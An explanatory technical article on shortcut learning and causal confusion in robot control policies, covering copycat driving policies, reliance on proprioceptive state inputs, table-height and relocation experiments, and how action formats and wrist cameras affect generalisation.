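# Shortcut learning and reliance on single input channels in robot control policies

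## How robot policies use cameras and body sensors, and what a shortcut is

A robot control policy is a function that takes in what a robot senses and outputs what the robot should do next. In most current systems, it is a neural network trained on recordings of people operating the robot. This training can produce a fault called shortcut learning, in which the network bases its actions on something that happened to be true in the recordings, such as the spot where a cup always stood, and fails when the cup stands elsewhere. Often the policy relies on a single input channel, such as a camera, the instruction, or the sensors in the robot's joints. Any one of these may be enough to predict the recorded actions, so a policy can neglect the others with little or no loss of accuracy on its training data.

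### What each input supplies

A robot arm that handles objects usually uses one or more cameras fixed in the room or on the robot's body, and often another on the wrist. The images show where the objects are and whether the gripper is holding anything, but they also contain much that is irrelevant to the task. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these systems, contains about 150,000 numbers, and moving one object slightly changes only a small share of them.

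Proprioception is the robot's reading of its own body: its joint angles, how far its gripper is open, and the pose (position and orientation) of its end-effector, the hand or gripper at the end of the arm. Robotics papers call these readings the state, and a policy that receives them has a state input. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) use a state of seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. These numbers are compact and precise, but they contain no information about the objects around the robot. They are also unusually close to the policy's output. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* that proprioception is the only input in the same physical space as the actions the policy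 outputs.

The camera and body-sensor channels overlap. An outside camera sees the arm, and the wrist camera's view depends on where the hand is, so the images also contain much of the information about the robot's state. Jung and Park (2026) note in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* that a new starting pose changes both the joint readings and the images, so experimenters can't tell from a drop in performance alone which change caused it.

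The evidence that a state input helps is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that recent large policies take one "almost universally", then trained the same model with no state and with five different ways of feeding the state in. On 45 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 trials each, the version without state succeeded 54.6% of the time and the versions with it between 55.7% and 57.7%. The 95% interval on the gain excluded zero only for the best of the five (0.2 to 6.1 points). That version gained 7.0 points on pick-and-place tasks. The state vector also included the position of the robot's wheeled base, so part of the benefit may come from information about where in the kitchen the robot stood. In an appendix to the earlier *Octo* paper, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) remarked that policies with proprioception "seemed generally worse", but gave no figures. They suspected causal confusion,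 in which an imitator mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for its cause.

### Behaviour cloning

Most of these policies come from behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task, usually by remote control, while a computer stores at each moment $t$ the observation $o_t$ (images, and the state if the policy is to have it) and the action $a_t$ that the person commanded. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, describe the problem in its simplest form as supervised regression from observations to actions. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make a loss small over the set of demonstrations $D$. For continuous actions the standard loss is the mean squared error:

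$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(o_t,a_t)\sim D}\;\lVert \pi_\theta(o_t)-a_t\rVert^2$$

Some policies divide each action dimension into bins and use cross-entropy, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the bin that contains the recorded action. Both are cases of the more general objective that Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, write down, the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

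$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IL}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(o_t,a_t)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$$

If the policy's output is a Gaussian distribution of fixed width, maximizing the likelihood of the recorded actions is equivalent to minimizing the squared error. Several newer systems add random noise to the recorded actions and train the network to remove it, given the observation. This lets a policy represent two good ways of doing the same thing, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, where plain regression would tend to average them.

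None of these losses has a term for the object, the goal or the demonstrator's reasons. A policy can reach a low loss by predicting the recorded commands from any information in the observation. Researchers measure task success only later, when they run the policy and count how often it succeeds.

### Absolute and relative actions

An absolute action specifies a target pose, either as a point for the hand to reach or as a set of joint angles. A relative action specifies a displacement from the current pose. If the end-effector has pose $p_t$ at time $t$, a relative action is $a_t=\Delta p_t$, and applying it gives the next pose, $p_{t+1}=p_t\oplus\Delta p_t$. Relative actions can also specify changes in joint angles, but then the hand's movement depends on the arm's posture. If the joint angles are $q_t$, the hand moves by $\Delta p_t=f(\Delta q_t,q_t)$, where $f$ comes from the geometry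 of the arm. For example, turning the elbow by five degrees moves the hand in different directions from different starting postures.

Researchers disagree about which command format to prefer. Chi and colleagues got consistently better results when their policy commanded positions rather than velocities, and they suggest that position commands suffer less from the accumulation of small errors. Zhao and colleagues (2025) rule out absolute actions, arguing that a policy that predicts absolute poses simply learns fixed mappings tied to the training trajectories. The two views are compatible, since a command format can work well for smooth control in familiar scenes but cope badly with a moved object.

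### The systems and the benchmark

Seven systems appear repeatedly in the experiments on shortcuts. Four of them, OpenVLA, pi-0, pi-0.5 and GR00T, are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. VLAs are usually built on a model pretrained on images and text from the web. Many of the seven systems predict a chunk, a short run of consecutive actions, instead of one action at a time.

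- ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, developed for a cheap two-armed robot, takes four camera images and the current joint positions. It puts out target joint positions, which are absolute actions.
- Diffusion Policy, the noise-removing method of Chi and colleagues, can run with or without a state input. In the image version of their test task Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the policy also receives the position of the end-effector.
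- Octo is a general-purpose policy trained on 800,000 robot episodes. It takes images plus either an instruction or a picture of the goal, and puts out relative end-effector actions. It has no state input as released, though users can add one when they train it further on their own robot.
- OpenVLA takes a single camera image and an instruction and has no state input, as *OpenVLA* (2024) describes. A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, adds further cameras and a state input; it comes from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).
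- pi-0, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes two or three images, an instruction and the joint angles. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, have it predict chunks of 50 actions.
- pi-0.5, its successor, also takes a state input, which covers the joints, the gripper, the height of the torso and the velocity of the base. According to *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025), the model receives these readings as text tokens and commands target poses for the arms.
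- GR00T is a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA for humanoid robots and robot arms. The first version, in *GR00T N1* (2025), takes images, an instruction and the state, and predicts chunks of 16 actions. Jung and Park worked with version N1.5; NVIDIA (2026) released an early version of N1.7 in April 2026.

Many of the tests take place in LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations for each. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tasks to study robots that learn one task after another, and divided them into four suites. The first three have ten tasks each. In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot has to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and only their location tells them apart. LIBERO-Object changes the object to pick up, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout but changes what the robot should do with them. The fourth suite,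 LIBERO-100, mixes all these kinds of variation over 90 short tasks and ten long ones. Papers on VLAs, such as *Libra-VLA* (2026), now commonly report the ten long tasks as the fourth suite and call it LIBERO-Long.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *LIBERO-PRO* that each of LIBERO's usual test tasks has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as its training task, with the objects' starting positions shifted only slightly.

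### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the right action in the training data but fails when an incidental pattern in that data no longer holds. Zhou and colleagues name several such patterns that VLAs appear to depend on, including the usual layout of a scene and the usual position of an object. A one-dimensional example shows why demonstrations can fail to rule out a shortcut.

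Suppose a hand moves along a line towards an object. Let $h$ be the position of the hand and $x$ the position of the object, both in metres, and let $k$ be a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the remaining distance the hand covers at each step. Two rules might produce the hand's displacement:

$$\text{Rule A:}\quad a=k\,(x-h)\qquad\qquad \text{Rule B:}\quad a=k\,(0.40-h)$$

Rule A needs the object's position, which only a camera can supply, while Rule B needs only the hand's position, which the state input gives directly. If the object was at 0.40 m in every demonstration, both rules and any blend of them give identical actions at every step and have zero loss. More demonstrations with the object at 0.40 m could not distinguish the rules, and neither could a test with the object in that same position.

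Real demonstrations are never quite so uniform, but a little variation changes less than one might hope. Let the object's position vary around 0.40 m with a standard deviation of 1 cm, while the distance from hand to object varies over the recordings with a standard deviation of 30 cm. The error of rule B is then $k(x-0.40)$, with a variance of $k^2\times 1\ \text{cm}^2$, against a total variance in the actions of $k^2\times 900\ \text{cm}^2$. Rule B leaves one part in 900 unexplained and accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. (The 30 cm has to be a standard deviation. Distances spread evenly over a 30 cm range have a standard deviation of only 8.7 cm, and rule B then accounts for about 98.7%.)

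If the object is now at 0.50 m and the hand starts at zero, with $k=0.5$, rule A moves the hand to 0.25 m, then 0.375 m, and continues toward the object. Rule B moves it to 0.20 m, then 0.30 m, slowing just as smoothly, but stops at 0.40 m, 10 cm short. Rule B therefore never completes the task, even though it explained 99.9% of the variance.

With perfect information, rule A still has a slightly lower loss, but a policy has to estimate the object's position from pixels, and its estimate will contain some error. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 cm, twice that of the object's real position, the blend of the two rules with the smallest squared error gives the camera's estimate a weight of $1^2/(1^2+2^2)=0.2$ and the remembered 0.40 m a weight of 0.8. With the object at 0.50 m, the hand then stops at about 0.42 m. In this case, relying mostly on the shortcut minimizes the loss. The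 training process can also favour the simpler input. The direct remedy is more varied data. If the positions of the object and the hand varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 30 cm, rule B would explain only half of the variance.

The input rule B needs also depends on the action format. With relative actions, rule B requires the hand's position, so removing the state input makes the rule harder to carry out, though a camera that sees the arm against a familiar background could still reveal the position. With absolute actions and $k=1$, rule B becomes the constant command "go to 0.40 m" and needs no input.

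A policy can use the state without taking a shortcut, as rule A does by including $h$. Rule B is a defect when people expect the robot to go to the object wherever it is, but not on a production line where a fixture holds every part at 0.40 m.

### Three ways to test for one

A relocation test moves objects or surfaces from their training positions. A masking test blanks or covers one input and measures how much the policy's behaviour changes. A conflict test makes two inputs disagree, for instance by pairing the gripper reading of a successful grasp with an image of the object still lying on the table, and records which one the policy follows.

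A drop in the success rate is weak evidence in any of these tests, because the altered scene may be out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data), and a policy can fail on unfamiliar input for many reasons. How the policy fails is stronger evidence. A hand that wanders after the object has moved could have almost any fault, but one that travels smoothly to 0.40 m and closes on nothing has very probably followed rule B. Masking needs particular care because the demonstrations may contain no black camera images. Jung and Park, who blanked the wrist cameras of a simulated humanoid, therefore treat the result as a measure of sensitivity to an input, not of how much that input causes the behaviour. To test causation, they swapped the values of a few arm joints between two starting poses and ran the robot from the resulting postures, so that the cameras and joint sensors still agreed.

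## Driving policies that copied their own previous action

Causal confusion, which the Octo developers suspected in their state input, first drew attention in policies that drove cars and played video games. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced it with a hypothetical example in which two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both models reach a low training loss, but model A learns to brake only when the light is on, and on the road the light stays off until the car brakes. Model B has to rely on cues from the road ahead, such as a pedestrian, and drives well.

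The light is an effect of braking, and model A treats it as a cause. The light predicts braking well in the recordings because braking lasts for many frames, so a driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking. The studies of this problem from 2019 and 2020 are dated, because they used much smaller networks than today's VLAs and had them predict one action at a time.

### More information, worse performance

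De Haan and colleagues reproduced the fault in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to climb a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One also received the previous action, either as an extra number in its input or as a digit printed on the game screen. The other received random noise in place of the extra number, or the unaltered screen. Both networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. But when the networks controlled the car, robot or game, the one with the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or failed completely. In Pong it scored lower despite having a lower error on held-out demonstrations.

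In these tests, the researchers added the misleading input themselves. For a more natural case, they reprinted results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who had trained driving policies in the game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past positions.

| Policy | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
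| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction of the driver's actions. The policy with the history predicted better, yet it drove about half as far and collided about twice as often. The collision counts varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72 with the history, 3.38 ± 2.55 without). De Haan's team, not Wang's, attributed the gap to causal confusion.

### Why validation loss can fall while driving gets worse

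*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the mechanism with a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right in every frame except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle.

An example with invented numbers shows how a policy can predict actions more accurately and still be useless at driving. Suppose each recording has 100 frames. In the first 40, the light is red and the driver brakes. In the next 10, the light is green, but the driver has not reacted yet and still brakes. In the last 50, the driver presses the throttle. Two policies learn from many such recordings, and each outputs the most common action for the input it receives.

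1. The first policy receives only the colour of the light. Green goes with the throttle in 50 frames out of 60, so the policy presses the throttle on green. It is wrong in the 10 reaction frames and has an accuracy of 90%.
2. The second policy also receives the previous action. In 11 frames the light is green and the previous action was the brake, and in 10 of those 11 the driver went on braking. The policy therefore brakes. It is wrong only in the frame where the driver sets off, so its accuracy is 99%.
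3. Held-out recordings give the same two figures, since they contain the same proportions. The second policy has not overfitted. The previous action really does help to predict the next one.
4. On the road, the first policy sets off as soon as the light is green. The second brakes, its own braking becomes the previous action in the next frame, and it never moves.

During validation, the previous action always comes from the human driver, so after the second policy's one mistake, the next frame contains the driver's correct action and the policy is right again. On the road, the policy's own mistake becomes its next input, and it repeats the mistake because it always takes the most common action. A policy that instead drew its actions at random in the learned proportions would press the throttle in one such frame out of 11, so it would set off after about 11 frames on average.

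### Choosing among possible causes

De Haan and colleagues proposed to train a policy for every possible set of causes and then find by experiment which one works. If an observation consists of $n$ variables, each of which may or may not influence the expert, there are $2^n$ candidates. One network can stand in for all of them if it receives a mask $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones that blanks some of the variables. Training minimizes

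$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\,\ell\big(f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]),\,A\big)\big]$$

where $X$ is the observation, $A$ the expert's action, $\ell$ the loss and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. The masks are random.

The second stage picks a mask in one of two ways. In the first, the network runs whole episodes under different masks, and a linear regression of total reward on the masks estimates how much each variable helps or hurts. In the second, an expert labels the states where the masked policies disagree most.

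On MountainCar and Hopper, running tens of episodes was enough to identify the true causes and bring performance close to that of the network without the extra input. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a rival method that practises until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. In DAgger, the standard remedy, an expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches. It needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the Atari games, running episodes helped but asking the expert did not.

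Statistical analysis of the recordings could not have replaced the experiments. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, and the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Controlling for the preceding state and action reduced all three figures to below 0.03 bits, so a standard test would have rejected the true causes along with the previous action.

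The method also assumes that each variable represents one thing, but pixels do not. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's variables, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method used episode rewards and from −140 to −165 when it used expert labels. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) later removed the need for both by varying the starting state, but its method still needed separate variables and was tested on only two simple control systems.

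Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that separate variables are unnecessary, and they applied the masks to ACT's image features. In their simulation, a two-armed robot picked up a red cube and passed it to its other hand, while six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places. Plain ACT succeeded in 89% of trials, but in only 23% after the researchers removed the six cubes. With the chosen mask, it succeeded in 96% of trials with the six cubes and 82% without them. A random mask gave 48% without them, so part of the gain probably comes from hiding features during training. Varying the irrelevant cubes in the demonstrations worked at least as well, reaching 91% at best. Even without the six cubes, plain ACT touched the red cube in 87% of trials, so it could still find it. Most of its failures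 came later, in lifting the cube and handing it over.

### The car that would not restart

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar fault that they had not introduced deliberately. Their policies drove in the simulator CARLA using a camera image, a navigation command and the car's own speed. Speed corresponds to a robot's state input, and a policy needs it to tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. But in the recordings, a car that is stopped, for instance at a red light, is nearly always still stopped in the next frame. The policies associated low speed with no acceleration, so they stopped too often and had trouble restarting. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem.

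The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the episodes that failed because the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with more data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most scenarios. All the recordings came from one simulated town, so the extra hours added little variety but many more waiting cars.

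The remedy was to train the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose the controls. This made the image features capture visual signs of motion, so the network had less need for the speed input. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart, and the paper called the remedy "not a final solution". Retraining with another random seed could also change success by up to 42% on tasks with traffic, so the smaller gains are weak evidence that the remedy helped. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that newer driving systems still rely on the car's own motion at the expense of the scene, and proposes separate network branches for the two.

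### Removing the previous action

Wen and colleagues named the narrower fault the copycat problem. They expected it wherever an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations. A copying policy's actions should be easier to predict from its earlier actions than an expert's are from the expert's own. They tested this on six simulated bodies, giving the policies joint positions from two successive moments but no velocities, then used a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitator was more predictable than the expert on all six. On Hopper, the network's squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some imitators of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never moved from rest.

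The second moment was still worth having. It raised the reward on five of the six bodies, though the imitators stayed well below the expert, so the aim was to keep the history and remove only the temptation to copy. Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary $D$, tries to recover the previous action from the features, and the encoder learns to prevent it:

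$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t),a_t\big)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(e_t,a_t),a_{t-1}\big)$$

Successive actions are similar, so erasing everything about $a_{t-1}$ would also erase much of what the policy needs to predict $a_t$. The adversary also receives $a_t$, so the encoder benefits only from removing information about $a_{t-1}$ that $a_t$ doesn't already provide. The full method also limits how much information the features can carry.

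The method raised the reward on Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert, and on the walking robot Walker2d from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. With the adversary alone, the error on held-out Hopper demonstrations was more than ten times the ordinary imitator's, but the reward was 683, more than twice as high. The method did not significantly improve performance on camera images.

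### Longer histories in robot arms

Diffusion policies may have the opposite fault of depending too little on their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict each action from the one before, then divided the error on expert demonstrations by the error on the policy's own runs. A ratio above 1 suggests copying. Older regression policies scored above 1, but diffusion policies with long histories scored far below it, and their actions depended on past actions roughly 10 to 100 times less than the experts' did. The ratio describes only behaviour, so erratic movement would lower it regardless of what information the policy used.

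One remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones. On four real tasks that required memory, such as counting scoops, policies trained this way succeeded 70% of the time on average, against 15% for policies without a history. Policies that had the history but were not trained this way scored near zero on three of the four tasks.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, question how general that failure is. They trained close to 200 diffusion policies and found that lengthening the history often did little harm, given a suitable network design and enough data. The design Torne and colleagues used did badly in these tests, which could explain the near-zero scores. Agarwal and colleagues also attribute part of the gain from past-token prediction to the separate step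 of freezing the image encoder after training it on short histories. However, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that freezing the encoder made policies with histories substantially worse. The two results have not been reconciled, and Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

Sobol Mark and colleagues also give a recent example in which validation improved but behaviour got worse. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed, so it needed to remember how many it had pressed. The researchers trained the image encoder to report the true count. The encoder's accuracy at this rose on unseen expert demonstrations, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. They attribute this to poor coverage, because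 the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length and expert demonstrations contain few of the messy ones that a policy creates for itself. Their method uses a vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as each button press, and shows the policy only those.

Broader data may also protect against causal confusion. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave pi-0.6, a successor of pi-0.5, several seconds of past images and a running written summary for tasks lasting up to fifteen minutes. The model performed well without special protection against causal confusion, which they tentatively attribute to large and diverse training data. Codevilla's extra hours of driving lacked that diversity because they were all in one town.

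The same fault can arise through a different input. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to correct a large policy, using data from moments when a person took over the controls. The network's target was the person's action minus the large policy's action. If the network also receives the large policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it then has to learn the whole task from a few takeovers. They proved this for a network that can represent any function, and left that input out of their system. Success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% with the large policy, pi-0.5, alone to 53.3% after two hours of human data.

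Most VLAs still act on the current time step alone, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), partly because histories take a lot of computation to process and partly because of these misleading cues. But a single time step can still reveal the previous action. ACT, for example, takes the current joint positions as input and outputs target positions. If the arm keeps up with its commands, the current positions are almost the same as the last target, and the next target is usually close to them. Both of Wen and colleagues' conditions then hold without any history. Copying the current positions is less accurate when the policy predicts a long chunk of actions, because the arm will have moved by the end of the chunk, but the positions can still indicate which part of a familiar movement comes next.

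## A raised table: policies that memorised where the arm should be

A policy that uses the arm's position to tell which part of a familiar movement comes next should fail when the same movement has to happen somewhere else. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the height of a table. They fine-tuned pi-0 on 300 demonstrations, about five hours of data, in which an arm picked up a pen and put it in a pen holder. In every demonstration, the table was 80 cm high and the holder stood in the same place, while the pen's position varied within a limited area. The policy received the state and images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and output relative end-effector actions.

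The policy succeeded in all 30 trials at 80 cm, but in none of the 30 at 72 cm and none of the 30 at 90 cm. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task.

### Shifting the state reading

The researchers then ran the policy at the same two heights but shifted the state reading by the change in table height, so that the hand appeared to be where it would have been over an 80 cm table. Success returned to 30 out of 30 at both heights.

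To see why this isolates the state input, let $H$ be the height of the table and $h$ the height of the hand above it, both in centimetres. The state gives the hand's height in fixed coordinates, $z=H+h$. The wrist camera travels with the hand, so its image $I(h)$ depends mainly on $h$. The policy $\pi$ then computes:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Training:}\quad & \pi\big(I(h),\;80+h\big)\\ \text{Raised table:}\quad & \pi\big(I(h),\;90+h\big)\\ \text{Raised table, shifted state:}\quad & \pi\big(I(h),\;90+h-10\big)=\pi\big(I(h),\;80+h\big)\end{aligned}$$

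With the shift, these inputs match the training inputs again, except for the overhead image, because a raised table looks different from above. The output is a displacement, so the action that was right at 80 cm is also right at 90 cm. The overhead image and the posture the arm needed to reach the new table were equally unfamiliar with and without the shift. Only the state reading differed between the runs that all failed and the runs that all succeeded, so it caused the failures.

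The success counts don't show how the policy used the reading. It may have followed something like rule B in the earlier one-dimensional example and steered the hand to a remembered height. The hand would then stop about 8 cm above the pen on the 72 cm table and press down into the tabletop on the 90 cm table. Or the reading may have been out-of-distribution, which can make a network's output erratic. This second explanation is plausible for the 72 cm table, where a hand close to the pen gives a lower reading than any in the demonstrations. It is less plausible for the 90 cm table, where the readings near the pen did occur in training, but when the hand was 10 cm higher above the pen. On that table the policy received a reading and a wrist image that had each occurred in training but never together, much as in a conflict test, and it failed every time.

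The policy probably used its cameras for part of the task, since it picked up the pen every time at 80 cm even though the pen's position varied. But the holder never moved in the demonstrations, and when the researchers moved it by 5 or 10 cm, the success rate fell to zero.

### Noise, varied heights and no state at all

Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of making the policy less dependent on the height reading. These are the successes out of 30 at each table height:

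| State input | Wrist cameras | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | One ordinary | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted by the change in height | One ordinary | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random error added to the height | One ordinary | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| None | One ordinary | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| None | Two wide-angle | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The random error was at most 5 cm in either direction. If it was uniform, its standard deviation was only 2.9 cm, so the height reading remained fairly informative and still somewhat useful to the policy. The reading is 8 cm from its training value on the 72 cm table and 10 cm from it on the 90 cm table, both beyond the largest error in training. The larger shift may be why the policy did worse on the 90 cm table. *Adapt Your Body* (Kuang, You and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more elaborate form of state noise, scaled to the gap between the states in the demonstrations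 and those the robot encounters when it runs the policy. Kuang withdrew the paper the day after submitting it, with the comment "Need further modification", so its results can't count as evidence.

Leaving out the state altogether worked better than noise. But on the 90 cm table, with the same cameras, the policy without a state succeeded 17 times and the policy with a shifted state 30 times. A height reading was therefore useful as long as it was correct relative to the table. The harm came from measuring height from a point that did not move with the table. (The exact benefit of removing the state with one ordinary camera is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues report two figures for it. The counts in the table above come to 78% over the two new heights, but they give 87% elsewhere.)

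They also tried more varied data with the two wide-angle cameras, collecting 30 demonstrations at each of ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm. The policy trained on this data with state input succeeded in 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm. With the same cameras, the success rate was 63% with noise added to the state and 98% with the state removed. Neither training on two tasks together nor using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, produced any successes.

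Zhao and colleagues concluded that state inputs "inherently limit spatial generalization". The varied-data test is too weak to support this, because both test heights were outside the demonstrated range, one by 3 cm and the other by 6 cm. The policy extrapolated badly, but demonstrations from 70 to 92 cm might have made it work at both heights even with its state input.

### Other tasks and other policies

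Removing the state also helped on four other tasks. Averaged over three pick-and-place tasks, success at new table heights rose from 0% to 85%. Averaged over all five tasks, success after horizontal shifts rose from 6% to 64%. When a two-armed robot had to fold a shirt after the researchers had moved one arm sideways by 15 cm, or both arms in opposite directions, success rose from 18% to 83%. When a robot with a movable torso had to open a fridge that had shifted by 5 or 10 cm, take out a bottle and close the door, success rose from 12% to 78%. The researchers had collected 10,000 episodes for these larger tasks, so a large dataset did not prevent the fault when the layout hardly varied.

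ACT and Diffusion Policy had the same fault as pi-0. On the pen task with wide-angle cameras, ACT with a state input never succeeded at new heights and succeeded in 8% of trials after horizontal shifts. Without the state input, it succeeded in 93% and 52%. Removing the state input raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from zero on both tests to 87% and 53%.

In familiar layouts, the state made almost no difference. Policies with and without it both scored 100% on the three pick-and-place tasks, and pi-0 averaged 93.8% on LIBERO with the state and 94.5% without.

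Two further results favour leaving the state out. When Zhao and colleagues cut the number of pen demonstrations from 300 towards 50, success rates fell much less for the policies without the state, even in the training layout. They also adapted the shirt-folding policies from one two-armed robot to another with 100 new demonstrations. After 5,000 training steps, the policy without the state succeeded in 70% of trials and the one with it in 33%. After 10,000 steps, the rates were 97% and 77%. The first robot measured its hand positions from the table and the second from its own body, so the state no longer meant the same thing.

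In all these comparisons, the policies without state input had also been fine-tuned without it. Blanking the state input of a policy trained with it is a harsher change, because the policy has learned to depend on it.

### Why only relative end-effector actions worked

Zhao and colleagues tried four action formats in policies without a state input, and all four had a 100% success rate in the training layout. Policies using relative end-effector actions succeeded 98% of the time after a height shift and 58% after a horizontal shift. Those using absolute end-effector actions, absolute joint angles or relative joint angles never succeeded after either shift.

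Absolute actions fail because the wrist image doesn't show how high the table is. When the hand is 5 cm above the pen, the image is much the same at every table height, but the correct target height is different. In training data collected at 80 cm, that image is paired only with the target for an 80 cm table. To adjust to a new table height, the policy would have to infer it from the overhead view, which its training never rewarded.

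Relative joint angles fail for a less obvious reason. Let $q$ be the arm's joint angles in training and $q'$ the angles that put the hand in the same place relative to a raised table. For a small movement, the hand's displacement is approximately

$$\Delta p \approx J(q)\,\Delta q$$

where the matrix $J(q)$, called the Jacobian, gives the hand's movement per unit of rotation at each joint when the arm is in posture $q$. Suppose the task calls for the displacement $\Delta p^*$. In the simplest case, where the arm has just enough joints to produce it in one way, the demonstrations contain the joint change $\Delta q=J(q)^{-1}\Delta p^*$. On the raised table, the policy sees the same wrist image, has no joint reading, and puts out the same $\Delta q$. The hand then moves by

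$$\Delta p' \approx J(q')\,J(q)^{-1}\,\Delta p^*$$

which in general equals $\Delta p^*$ only if the two postures have the same Jacobian.

To estimate the size of the error, suppose an arm has two 40 cm links and moves in a vertical plane. Its hand is 50 cm in front of the shoulder and 20 cm below it, and has to move straight down 5 cm. To do this, the shoulder turns 6.8 degrees and the elbow turns 4.0 degrees in the opposite direction. If the table and the hand are 10 cm higher, the same two turns lower the hand by 4.7 cm and move it 1.1 cm outwards, which could be enough to miss a pen.

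The derivation shows only that each movement will be wrong. A policy that keeps receiving new images could correct some of the error, but in the experiment any such corrections were not enough. A joint reading would allow the policy to choose the right joint rotations for each posture, but it would also bring back the shortcut. With relative end-effector actions, the policy doesn't need this proprioceptive input, because the robot's ordinary control software uses the joint sensors to convert each displacement into joint movements.

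These zeros come from one task. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a much larger comparison with over 13,000 runs on real robots, also found that performance differed significantly between action formats.

### Cameras that help and cameras that harm

A policy without a state has to get everything from images, so Zhao and colleagues varied the cameras. An ordinary wrist camera covered 87 by 58 degrees and a wide-angle one 120 by 120 degrees. In the two-camera versions, one sat above the hand and one below. These are the success rates on the pen task without a state input:

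| Wrist cameras | Overhead camera | New heights | Horizontal shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 22% | 13% |
| One ordinary | Yes | 87% | 27% |
| Two ordinary | Yes | 92% | 40% |
| One wide-angle | Yes | 92% | 50% |
| Two wide-angle | Yes | 98% | 58% |
| Two wide-angle | No | 100% | 100% |

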